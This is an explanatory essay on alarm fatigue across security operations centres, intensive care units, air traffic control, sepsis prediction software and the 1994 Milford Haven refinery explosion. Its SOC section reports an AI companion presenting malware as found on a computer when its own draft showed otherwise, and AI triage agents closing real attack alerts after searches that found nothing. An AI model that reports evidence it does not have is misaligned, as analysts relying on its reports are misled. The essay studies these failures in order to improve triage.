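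The researchers at the university SOC built a different kind of assistant, an AI companion that does the lookups an analyst would otherwise do by hand and drafts the report. It cannot close a ticket or change any system. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily during the last four months of the fieldwork, and Banstola and colleagues examined 108 of their tickets.

The analysts barely used the companion until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Before that, it gave the same results as text, which a language model can invent, so they felt they had to repeat each lookup. They knew this model could not invent a picture. After the change, the companion's text reached the final report in most cases. The three heaviest users estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time, although one user's closing times don't clearly support this.

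They kept at least part of the companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 72. The following breakdown is derived from the published counts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst said benign | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, 15 were the Cloudflare tunnel alerts. The companion could detect that a tunnel was unusual, but none of its tools could show that students at this university often set up such tunnels.

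The companion labelled seven tickets malicious that the analyst had judged benign. Only one was a clear mistake by the companion. A computer had contacted a public service that reports a visitor's internet address, which triggered a rule because some password-stealing malware uses such services. The alert linked to a sample of that malware as background reading. The companion reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer, even though its own draft recorded that no matching process had turned up there.

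Five of the other six judgement calls depended on how much weight to give an outside address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known malware pattern. In four of these, the analysts closed the tickets because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The analysts and the companion may have been answering different questions. "Malicious" is a fair description of a blocked attack, but the attack may need no action, which is what "benign" often means in a busy SOC. The label matters because if the same attacker returns by another route, a search for earlier malicious activity will not find a ticket marked benign.

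In all seven conflicts, the AI raised the alarm and a person lowered it. The analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's benign verdicts. These may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently, and Microsoft's analysts were likely to accept benign verdicts that were wrong. If the companion and an analyst both missed an attack, it would count as agreement in the study.

On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the companion's statement that it was uncertain. They often had local knowledge that justified this, but unless they wrote it down, a colleague who opens the ticket later will see a confident conclusion and not know that the companion had been uncertain.

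These tickets were also atypical, because analysts chose which ones to give the companion and the SOC's managers let only experienced staff use it. One analyst said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Analysts who have never done the lookups by hand may be less able to notice when one is missing.

### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues studied what AI investigators do when evidence is missing. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. An AI agent received one alert at a time, could search the surrounding logs freely, and had to close or escalate each alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

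The team tried five common ways of organising such an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest ran up to three searches and then decided. Others searched step by step, took a majority vote among several investigations, or reviewed their own conclusions. Even the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Reviewing made results worse. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

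Many of the misses followed empty searches. The agent that searched step by step closed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, and 98.6% when none did. Four of the five agents closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding nothing. On harmless alerts, finding nothing changed the share they closed by less than three percentage points. This is a correlation, and the attacks that left fewer records might have been harder to recognise anyway. But the agents' decisions closely tracked the number of empty searches. The step-by-step agent escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search found something and 11.9% after two empty searches.

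The five agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding nothing, and 937 of these (82%) were harmless. Since 82% of all the alerts in the sample were harmless, the agents would have been right just as often if they had closed alerts at random.

An empty result is reassuring only if an attack would probably have produced a record. For a given search,

odds of attack afterwards = odds before × P(no records if attack) / P(no records if harmless).

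In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack. She runs a search that would find something in 95% of attacks and in 20% of harmless cases. If it finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.7%. But if there is a 30% chance that the search could not have found anything, because a log never arrived or she typed the wrong address, the same empty result should lower her estimate only to about 4%. If the log is missing altogether, her estimate should stay at 10%. The screen would look the same in all three cases.

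This happened with one attack alert in a second test, even though the logs were complete. The intruder was scanning a web server by requesting many different pages. The agent searched for other requests for the page named in the alert, found only the original request, and closed the alert. The evidence was in the requests for other pages, which the agent's search excluded.

Missing data is easy to mistake for safety because a monitor that has stopped working reports no events. OpenAI's change of server in July left a similar gap by erasing the agents' old messages, and in 2003 the operators of an American power grid worked from a display that had stopped updating without warning. Analysts seldom learn from experience to avoid this mistake, because they rarely hear when an alert they closed was a real attack.

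The wording of AI reports can make this worse. In a sample explanation, Microsoft's phishing agent calls an email harmless partly because "all analysis found no evidence of phishing, scam, or malware". The agent also cites some positive evidence, such as consistent branding, but it lists the reputation of the sender's domain as unknown, which a hurried analyst could easily read as clean.

The step-by-step agent wrongly closed three in ten attack alerts even when it had the records, so missing records do not explain all the failures. The security company Simbian tested 11 newer models on finding attacks in raw logs, and its chief executive told The Indian Express that none of them passed (*Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks*). The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, saw an average of 159 malicious events but reported only 113.

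### Requiring evidence that an alert is harmless

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires better evidence for closing an alert. It must either find positive evidence of a harmless cause or search thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. When a search finds nothing, the system records an open question unless the absence of results points to a harmless explanation. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides.

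With the same model and alerts, this system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The system's first agent may account for most of its performance. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text, though the full system raised fewer false alarms. If this result holds elsewhere, the easiest improvement would be to record "found nothing" separately from "found a harmless cause". A SOC could also do this on its human analysts' tickets.

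The test was easier than a real queue, however. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest, catching 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than the new system's. The system missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. It did better in the second test, which used a more varied attack, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts.

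Attack alerts were also far more common in both tests than in a real SOC. In the main test, the new system wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or about 1.2%. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, as in the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the same error rates would produce about 120 false escalations for every correct one.

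## Hospital and air traffic alarms: whether false alarms weaken the response to true ones

Field studies in hospitals and air traffic control appear to disagree about the cry-wolf effect, a weaker response to true alerts after many false ones. Nurses responded more slowly to alarms after many harmless ones, but air traffic controllers who received more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones. Hospitals and air traffic control are better places to test for the effect than security monitoring, where analysts seldom learn whether an alert they closed was a real attack. A camera can show how long a nurse took to reach a bed, and radar records show whether two aircraft were about to pass too close to each other.

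### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

Bedside monitors in intensive care track a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. They raise an alarm when a measurement leaves a set range or the software detects what looks like a dangerous heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

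Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious rhythm disturbances and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, so were about 80% of the other patients' alarms. About 32% of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who knows which alarm is sounding therefore has good reason to respond immediately to the first kind but finish her current task before responding to the second.

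Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 alarms as true for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. One patient accounted for 334 of them, and that patient's implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, when guidelines start to recommend treatment. Those 12 were all life-threatening, and five of the six patients died. Excluding the 334 alarms from one patient, the monitors raised nearly 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, for each of these emergencies.

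Some of the false alarms would have been hard to recognise at the bedside. Brushing one's teeth can produce a heart tracing that looks like a dangerous rhythm. In one such case, six of the seven recorded tracings looked dangerous and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat, but the bedside screen displayed only two tracings, neither of them the normal one. Other alarms were easy to prevent. One patient's monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because the patient's heart rate hovered just above the limit of 130 and the nurse had not raised the limit.

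Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded, so their count shows how much noise nurses worked in but not how it affected them. They describe a death in 2010 that followed several low heart rate alarms. Nobody on the unit recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. The investigators may have been right, but the staff might also have failed to recall the alarms because they were busy elsewhere.

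### How quickly nurses reached the room

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Two reviewers checked nearly every alarm and called it actionable if staff intervened, consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were not actionable.

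The researchers then examined potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door, and compared this with the number of harmless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Unit and earlier harmless alarms | Alarms timed | Nurse reached half within | Nurse reached 90% within |
|---|---|---|---|
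| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response time was ten times as long in the noisiest group as in the quietest. On the ward, the typical response was slightly faster in the noisiest group, and only the longest delays increased. The slowest tenth of responses in that group were to about six alarms, which could all have come from one or two children.

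The clock stopped when the nurse next entered or looked in, for any reason, so some of the longest delays, such as an hour, may mean that she ignored the alarm and later made a routine visit.

Bonafide and colleagues think alarm fatigue could explain the slowing, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. Workload is a serious rival explanation because a nurse who is busy with another child will reach the alarm late, and in the meantime a loose sensor will keep setting off harmless alarms and raise the count. The nurses also knew they were being filmed, and four of the 36 said they responded faster because of it. This is unlikely to have caused the slowing, though it might have hidden part of it.

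The study also provides little evidence about responses to true alarms, which are the ones that matter for the cry-wolf effect. If the overall rates held for the alarms the researchers timed, only about four of the 428 on the ward and 28 of the 219 in intensive care needed any action. The researchers therefore mostly measured how fast nurses responded to alarms that needed no action, and slowing down for those can be sensible.

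A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses could often tell critical alarms from the rest. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports 11,745 alarms, 50 of them critical. The median response time for all alarms was 10.4 minutes, but nurses reached the critical ones in about a minute on average.

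That is good evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect on that ward, but the result is partly circular if the researchers classified alarms as they had in the earlier study. A nurse who arrives within a minute may find a problem to treat, but after 20 minutes the child may have recovered, and the reviewers might then call the alarm harmless.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses in the 2017 study responded faster when they were early in their shift, had less than a year's experience, had only one patient, or had already responded to an alarm that needed intervention. They were also faster when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. Fatigue could explain why nurses slowed over a shift, and workload could explain why those with one patient were faster. The faster responses after a true alarm suggest that nurses also keep revising their estimate of how likely the next alarm is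 to be true.

Studies like these rarely measure fatigue itself. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Some people had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied real alerts in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. They used radar tracks to examine 495 alerts at American centres that handle aircraft between airports. They judged 45% of the alerts false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres.

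Controllers left more alerts unanswered at the centres with more false ones. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres took longer to respond. Often the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covers five facilities and gives nearly the same figures. It adds that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft coming too close together.

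This is a better test than the hospital studies, because it separates true alerts from false ones. Someone with good judgement would ignore more alerts when more are false, but still act on the true ones.

However, the result doesn't rule out a small effect. About 270 of the alerts were true, or roughly 54 per facility. If false alerts had tripled the rate at which controllers missed true ones, from 2% to 6%, the expected number of misses per facility would have risen from about one to about three. Five facilities are too few to distinguish that increase from chance.

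The controllers also did less well with conflicts that were hard to visualise. In these cases, where they most needed the alert system, they showed more reliance on it (trusting its silence) but less compliance with it (acting when it raised an alert). Wickens and colleagues concluded that the system needed no substantial change in general, but that engineers might modify it for these conflicts.

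Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, found higher rates of unnecessary alerts. They estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many were very brief. These figures help measure the burden on controllers but are not useful for testing the cry-wolf effect. Friedman-Berg and colleagues based their estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance.

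### Why nurses and controllers might differ

Controllers spend their shift watching the aircraft that the alerts are about, so an alert usually tells them about traffic they have already considered. Bonafide and colleagues, by contrast, timed responses only when no clinician was in the room, which excluded 44% of potentially critical alarms. On most alarms, the nurse's phone showed just a room number and the word "monitor". Response times for the excluded alarms, when a clinician was present and could look at the patient, would make a fairer comparison with controllers.

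It also helps to know why an alert is false. Suppose an alert system projects each aircraft's current path and predicts that a climbing aircraft will meet another. The controller has already told the pilot to level off below the other aircraft, so she understands the false alert at once and has no reason to distrust the next one. A nurse whose patient is brushing his teeth may see two alarming tracings and have to print the other five to find the normal one. If she doesn't print them, she may learn only that alarms are often wrong.

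Checking an alarm also takes a nurse much longer than it takes a controller. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per child per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. A nurse with three children at that rate would receive 19 alarms an hour. If each bedside visit took two minutes, she would spend 38 minutes of every hour on visits and find something important about once in five hours. A controller can usually check the same number of alerts by looking at a screen she is already watching.

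The fourth difference is how often alerts are true. If a share p of alerts is true, a check is worth making when

harm from a missed true alert / cost of a check > 1/p.

At the American centres p was 55%, so a controller should check an alert if missing a true one is more than about 1.8 times as bad as making a check. That threshold is easily met, so controllers should check every alert. On the children's ward p was 1%, which raises the ratio to 100. A missed emergency is surely worse than 100 checks, so nurses should still check every alarm at some point. But a nurse usually chooses between going now and going in ten minutes, and a delay does less harm than never going.

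Waiting can help the nurse judge whether an alarm matters. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, raised 565,413 alarms in the Kenyan newborn unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. An alarm that continues after that is more likely to matter. Drew and colleagues recommend letting hospitals set a delay before some alarms sound, which would filter out short alarms without asking the nurse to ignore any. True alarms would also start late, although half a minute is short compared with the response times on the children's ward.

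Hospitals and control centres differ in all four respects, so these field studies cannot show which matters most. Air traffic control in West Africa combines these factors differently. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts and classified 313 as false. The alerts were about as unreliable as the ward alarms, but they took up little time because they came only once a day on average over 11 months. Controllers also had other working tools for anticipating conflicts. The paper argues that frequent false alerts might still produce a cry-wolf effect if they share a sound with other alarms, since controllers could learn to disregard that sound whatever it means.

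### What laboratory experiments add

In the laboratory, researchers can change the share of true alarms and keep everything else the same. Bonafide and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that people in such experiments quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond slowly when many are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, in a 1995 paper the review cites, call this pattern probability matching. For example, a person who matches responds to about 75% of alarms when 75% are true.

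Matching is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. If a share p is true and she responds to a random share r, then

share of right choices = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p and r are both 75%, she is right 62.5% of the time and misses a quarter of the true alarms. If she responded to every alarm, she would be right 75% of the time and miss none. If p were 1%, matching r to p would make her miss 99 of every 100 true alarms.

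The nurses in the 2017 study did far better than that, presumably because real alarms do not all look alike. The type of alarm, the child's diagnosis and the last hour's events provide some evidence about whether an alarm is true. Laboratory experiments that remove such evidence can show that false alarms make people less willing to respond, but they probably exaggerate how many true alarms people would miss at work.

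Designers often accept extra false alarms so that a system misses fewer real events. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, which is operators' willingness to act on an alarm, while misses should mainly reduce reliance, which is their willingness to trust that no alarm means no problem. Operators who lose that trust have to keep watching the raw data themselves.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert system watched for other aircraft. As the system became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less, but their tracking improved. They may have trusted the system to miss nothing and left the watching to it, or they may have stopped spending time on its alerts. A supervisor who measured only tracking would see an improvement in both cases, but in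 the second the pilots would know less about the traffic around them.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids can save the patient, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and raises an alert when it is high. These alerts are harder to check than heart alarms, which a nurse can check by looking at the patient and the tracing. A sepsis alert may come before sepsis develops, so the patient may look much the same whether the alert is true or false.

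Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. According to a summary by the NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of stays. About 12% of the roughly 6,900 stays with an alert involved sepsis.

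The alerts also seldom gave clinicians new information. The model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom a clinician had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Air traffic controllers had also often acted before a conflict alert sounded, which Wickens and colleagues called desirable. In either setting, an alert does little harm if the person already understands the problem, but a hospital that buys a prediction model expects it to find cases nobody has noticed.

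Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic used a different definition of when sepsis begins, and that its analysis was not wrong. He considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise for clinical use. The definition matters because the same alert can be timely under one definition and late under another.

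### The second model

Epic released a rebuilt sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an unadjusted version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston.

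| Hospitals | Model | Sepsis cases caught | Share of flagged stays or visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second | 60% | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | Second | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues set each health system's alert threshold to catch 60% of cases so that they could compare the models fairly. The new model had about twice the precision, but most flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected or miss far more cases.

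The researchers also excluded from the 60% figure patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour of care, because the model is unreliable in that hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the catch rate there from 60% to about 42%. A nurse reassured by the lack of an alert would be most misled about patients who were already very ill when they arrived.

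### Counting alerts by patient or by score

The model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so the number of false alerts depends on how one counts. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient stay. The ratio rose to 24 to one, and the AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, when they checked hourly scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Wong and colleagues used a 12-hour window and estimate that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that sepsis followed.

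The usual count by stay makes the model look better than it is because, for patients who develop sepsis, it includes only scores from the last eight hours before onset and leaves out earlier false alerts. For everyone else, it includes the whole stay, but those stays are usually short. In the Boston study, half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, enough time for about 19 scores, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed nearly a week.

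Counting every score has problems too. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, even though a doctor might find it useful. If one patient's score stays high for six hours, that can count as six false alerts, although the nurse experienced one long alert. A hospital planning its staffing should count the messages people will receive, and that number depends on how often the software repeats an alert.

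Many hospitals limit repeat alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53, little better than guessing.

The problem with muting is that scores reach the alert threshold most often in the first two hours after arrival (13.6% of predictions, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later). Suppose a patient arrives at 8 p.m. and an alert appears at 8.30 p.m. because pain has raised his pulse. The nurse correctly dismisses it, and the software mutes his alerts until 4.30 a.m. If he develops an infection and his score rises again at 2 a.m., the software sends no alert. As in the cry-wolf effect, a false alarm has prevented a response to a true one, even if the nurse would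 have taken the second alert seriously.

The 0.53 figure may overstate the damage, though. If the first alert leads a doctor to start treatment, or to check the patient every hour, muting later alerts does very little harm. Muting does the most harm when someone dismisses the first alert and nobody checks the patient again. A safer rule might let a new alert through if the score rises well above the level the nurse dismissed, although neither study tested this.

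### How clinicians respond to sepsis alerts

None of this shows whether false sepsis alerts make clinicians respond less to true ones. The hospitals in the Boston study ran the model silently, so nobody saw its alerts. Tuttle and colleagues predict that 24 false alerts per true one would likely be unsustainable and might cause alert fatigue. Clinicians saw the alerts in the four-system study, but it was not designed to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

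Wong and colleagues compared the alerts with the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In the cases the model caught, the alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours earlier, depending on the health system. It is unclear how much of this interval was useful warning, because clinicians could see the alerts and may have placed some of those orders in response. If so, part of the interval is the time they took to act on the alert, and a slower response would make the model look better.

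A hospital could separate the two by showing the alerts for a random half of its patients, running the model silently for the rest, and comparing how soon septic patients in each group receive antibiotics. It could look for a cry-wolf effect by checking whether the benefit shrinks for staff who have recently seen many false alerts. The experience of nurses and controllers suggests it might. A clinician often can't see sepsis developing before the alert, and may not be able to tell why a score built from 66 measurements is high. Checking can require blood tests as well as a visit. But between one in eight and one in four of the patients flagged in the four health systems did have sepsis, whereas one in 100 alarms on the children's ward was actionable, so clinicians have much better reason to respond to the sepsis alerts.

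## The 1994 Milford Haven refinery explosion and limits on alarm rates

On the children's ward, about one alarm in 100 needed any action. At Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, most of the alarms were probably true, but two operators received about 275 in the 11 minutes before an explosion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted the alarms when it investigated. Engineers still use the case as a leading example of an alarm flood, in which more alarms arrive in a short time than one operator can read and act on.

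### A stuck valve and five hours of trouble

An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the refinery that morning, and lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil. Staff shut down most of the plant but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol and lighter products. The explosion came about five hours later.

A valve at the outlet of one of the cracker's columns had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the column, and once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system. That system leads to the flare, a tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas, and a drum along the way catches any liquid. The drum filled, and liquid ran into an outlet pipe that could not withstand it and broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited. The explosion injured 26 people,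 none of them seriously.

The most important alarm warned of a high liquid level in the flare drum. It meant that liquid would soon enter a pipe built for gas, and that someone had to stop the flow into the cracker. It appeared among hundreds of others, and the operators did not act on it in time.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the investigation, says the control panel's graphics "did not provide necessary process overviews". An overview could have revealed the fault by showing that liquid was entering the column and none was leaving. Without one, an operator had to collect and compare the flow readings while new alarms kept arriving. HSE recommended that refineries give operators an overview of the process, including comparisons of what goes in and what comes out.

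The alarms were only one cause. The summary also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Either a calmer control room or a working valve might have prevented the explosion.

### How many alarms two people can handle

Over the eleven minutes, an alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds on average. If the two operators had divided the alarms evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm.

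That is about a tenth of the time an operator needs. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an earlier analysis of videos of operators in realistic simulated emergencies. The researchers timed each kind of action and estimated that handling an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average. Other research suggests that people should not be busy for more than 80% of their time, which raises the time needed per alarm to 49 / 0.8, or about 61 seconds.

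At a minute per alarm, two operators could have dealt with 22 alarms in 11 minutes, or 8% of the 275 that arrived. Dealing with all of them would have taken nearly two hours and 20 minutes. If the operators had picked alarms at random, they would have had about a one in 12 chance of reaching any particular one, such as the flare drum alarm. They could not have kept up by being more diligent. HSE sensibly concluded that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

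### Why true alarms can hide their cause

False alarms and alarm floods both waste operators' attention, but better detection can reduce only false alarms. Even if a monitor had no false positives, a valve that stuck shut would still trigger correct alarms for a high level in one vessel, high pressure in the next, low flow further on and a stopped compressor, leaving the operator with more alarms than she could read.

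These alarms can also provide little more information than one alarm would. If a single high pressure sets off twenty alarms, an operator learns little from them beyond the fact that the pressure is high. An operator who reads them one by one may perceive them all without comprehending what is wrong, because no single alarm identifies the fault they share. The stuck valve at Milford Haven was especially hard to identify because the control system showed it as open, and sorting the alarms by time would not have put the valve first.

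The two problems should therefore be handled differently. Unlike a nurse on the children's ward, an operator in an alarm flood has little reason to expect the next alarm to be harmless. She needs help working out which alarms belong together and which to act on first. But the two problems often occur together, because a plant that produces many useless alarms on an ordinary day will keep producing them in an emergency.

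### The numerical limits

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The guide gives different limits on alarm rates for normal operation and for the first ten minutes after a major upset.

| Alarms per ten minutes | Average in steady operation | First ten minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
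| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

Reising and Montgomery filled gaps in the EEMUA guide by adding labels for 2–5 alarms in steady operation and 10–20 after an upset. EEMUA considers operators very likely to stop using the alarm system above 100 alarms in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was 250 per ten minutes, or 125 for each operator.

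The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, partly motivated by the link between accidents and poor alarm management, according to Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010). The international standard IEC 62682, which builds on ISA-18.2, appeared in 2014. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, draws on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA to define a flood as a rate that the operator cannot effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five. This lower threshold prevents a rate that hovers around ten from counting as a new flood every few minutes.

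Companies usually turn these standards into a table of targets. In one example from Emerson, which makes control systems, the target is one or two alarms per ten minutes for each operator, with action required above three. The plant should also spend less than 1% of its time in an alarm flood.

A plant can meet both targets even in a month when it has a disaster. Over a 30-day month, a flood of 275 alarms raises the average by only about 0.06 alarms per ten minutes. A plant could also have an 11-minute flood every day and still meet the 1% target, since 11 minutes is about 0.8% of a day. In an example from the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the average of 16.5 alarms an hour is just below the level that requires action, but a timeline shows long periods of unacceptable performance. To judge whether operators could cope with an emergency, a manager should look at the worst ten minutes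 of the year.

### What supports the numbers

The limit for upsets has reasonable support, since ten alarms take ten minutes if each takes about a minute. But the researchers made the one-minute estimate several years after EEMUA had chosen its limit, and it is an average over many kinds of alarm. EEMUA warns that even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response. The estimate also concerns how fast operators can work, so it doesn't show that someone who handles ten alarms in ten minutes understands what is happening to the plant.

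The same timing cannot justify the stricter limit for steady operation. Answering one alarm every ten minutes would take only about 8% of an operator's time. A low limit may still be sensible because operators have other work and each interruption disrupts it, but that is a judgement about the job, not about how quickly people can answer alarms.

Reising and Montgomery also checked whether plants could meet the limits. They collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. The overall average was 2.3, compared with about five in an earlier HSE survey.

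All 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms. Two never had more than 20 in a period, but they might not have had a serious upset. At 24 consoles, operators received more than 100 alarms in at least one period. These 37 consoles were probably better than most, because companies had data more readily available for the ones they managed well. The records are more than 20 years old, so they are poor evidence of how plants perform today.

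The study did not find one practice that explained low alarm rates. A statistical model that drew on 14 possible factors, including the size of the unit and how often staff reviewed alarms, accounted for just over half of the variation in average rates. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the best combination of factors after seeing only 40 sets of data. They concluded that companies need a continuing programme to measure and repair their alarm systems.

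### Priorities and repairs

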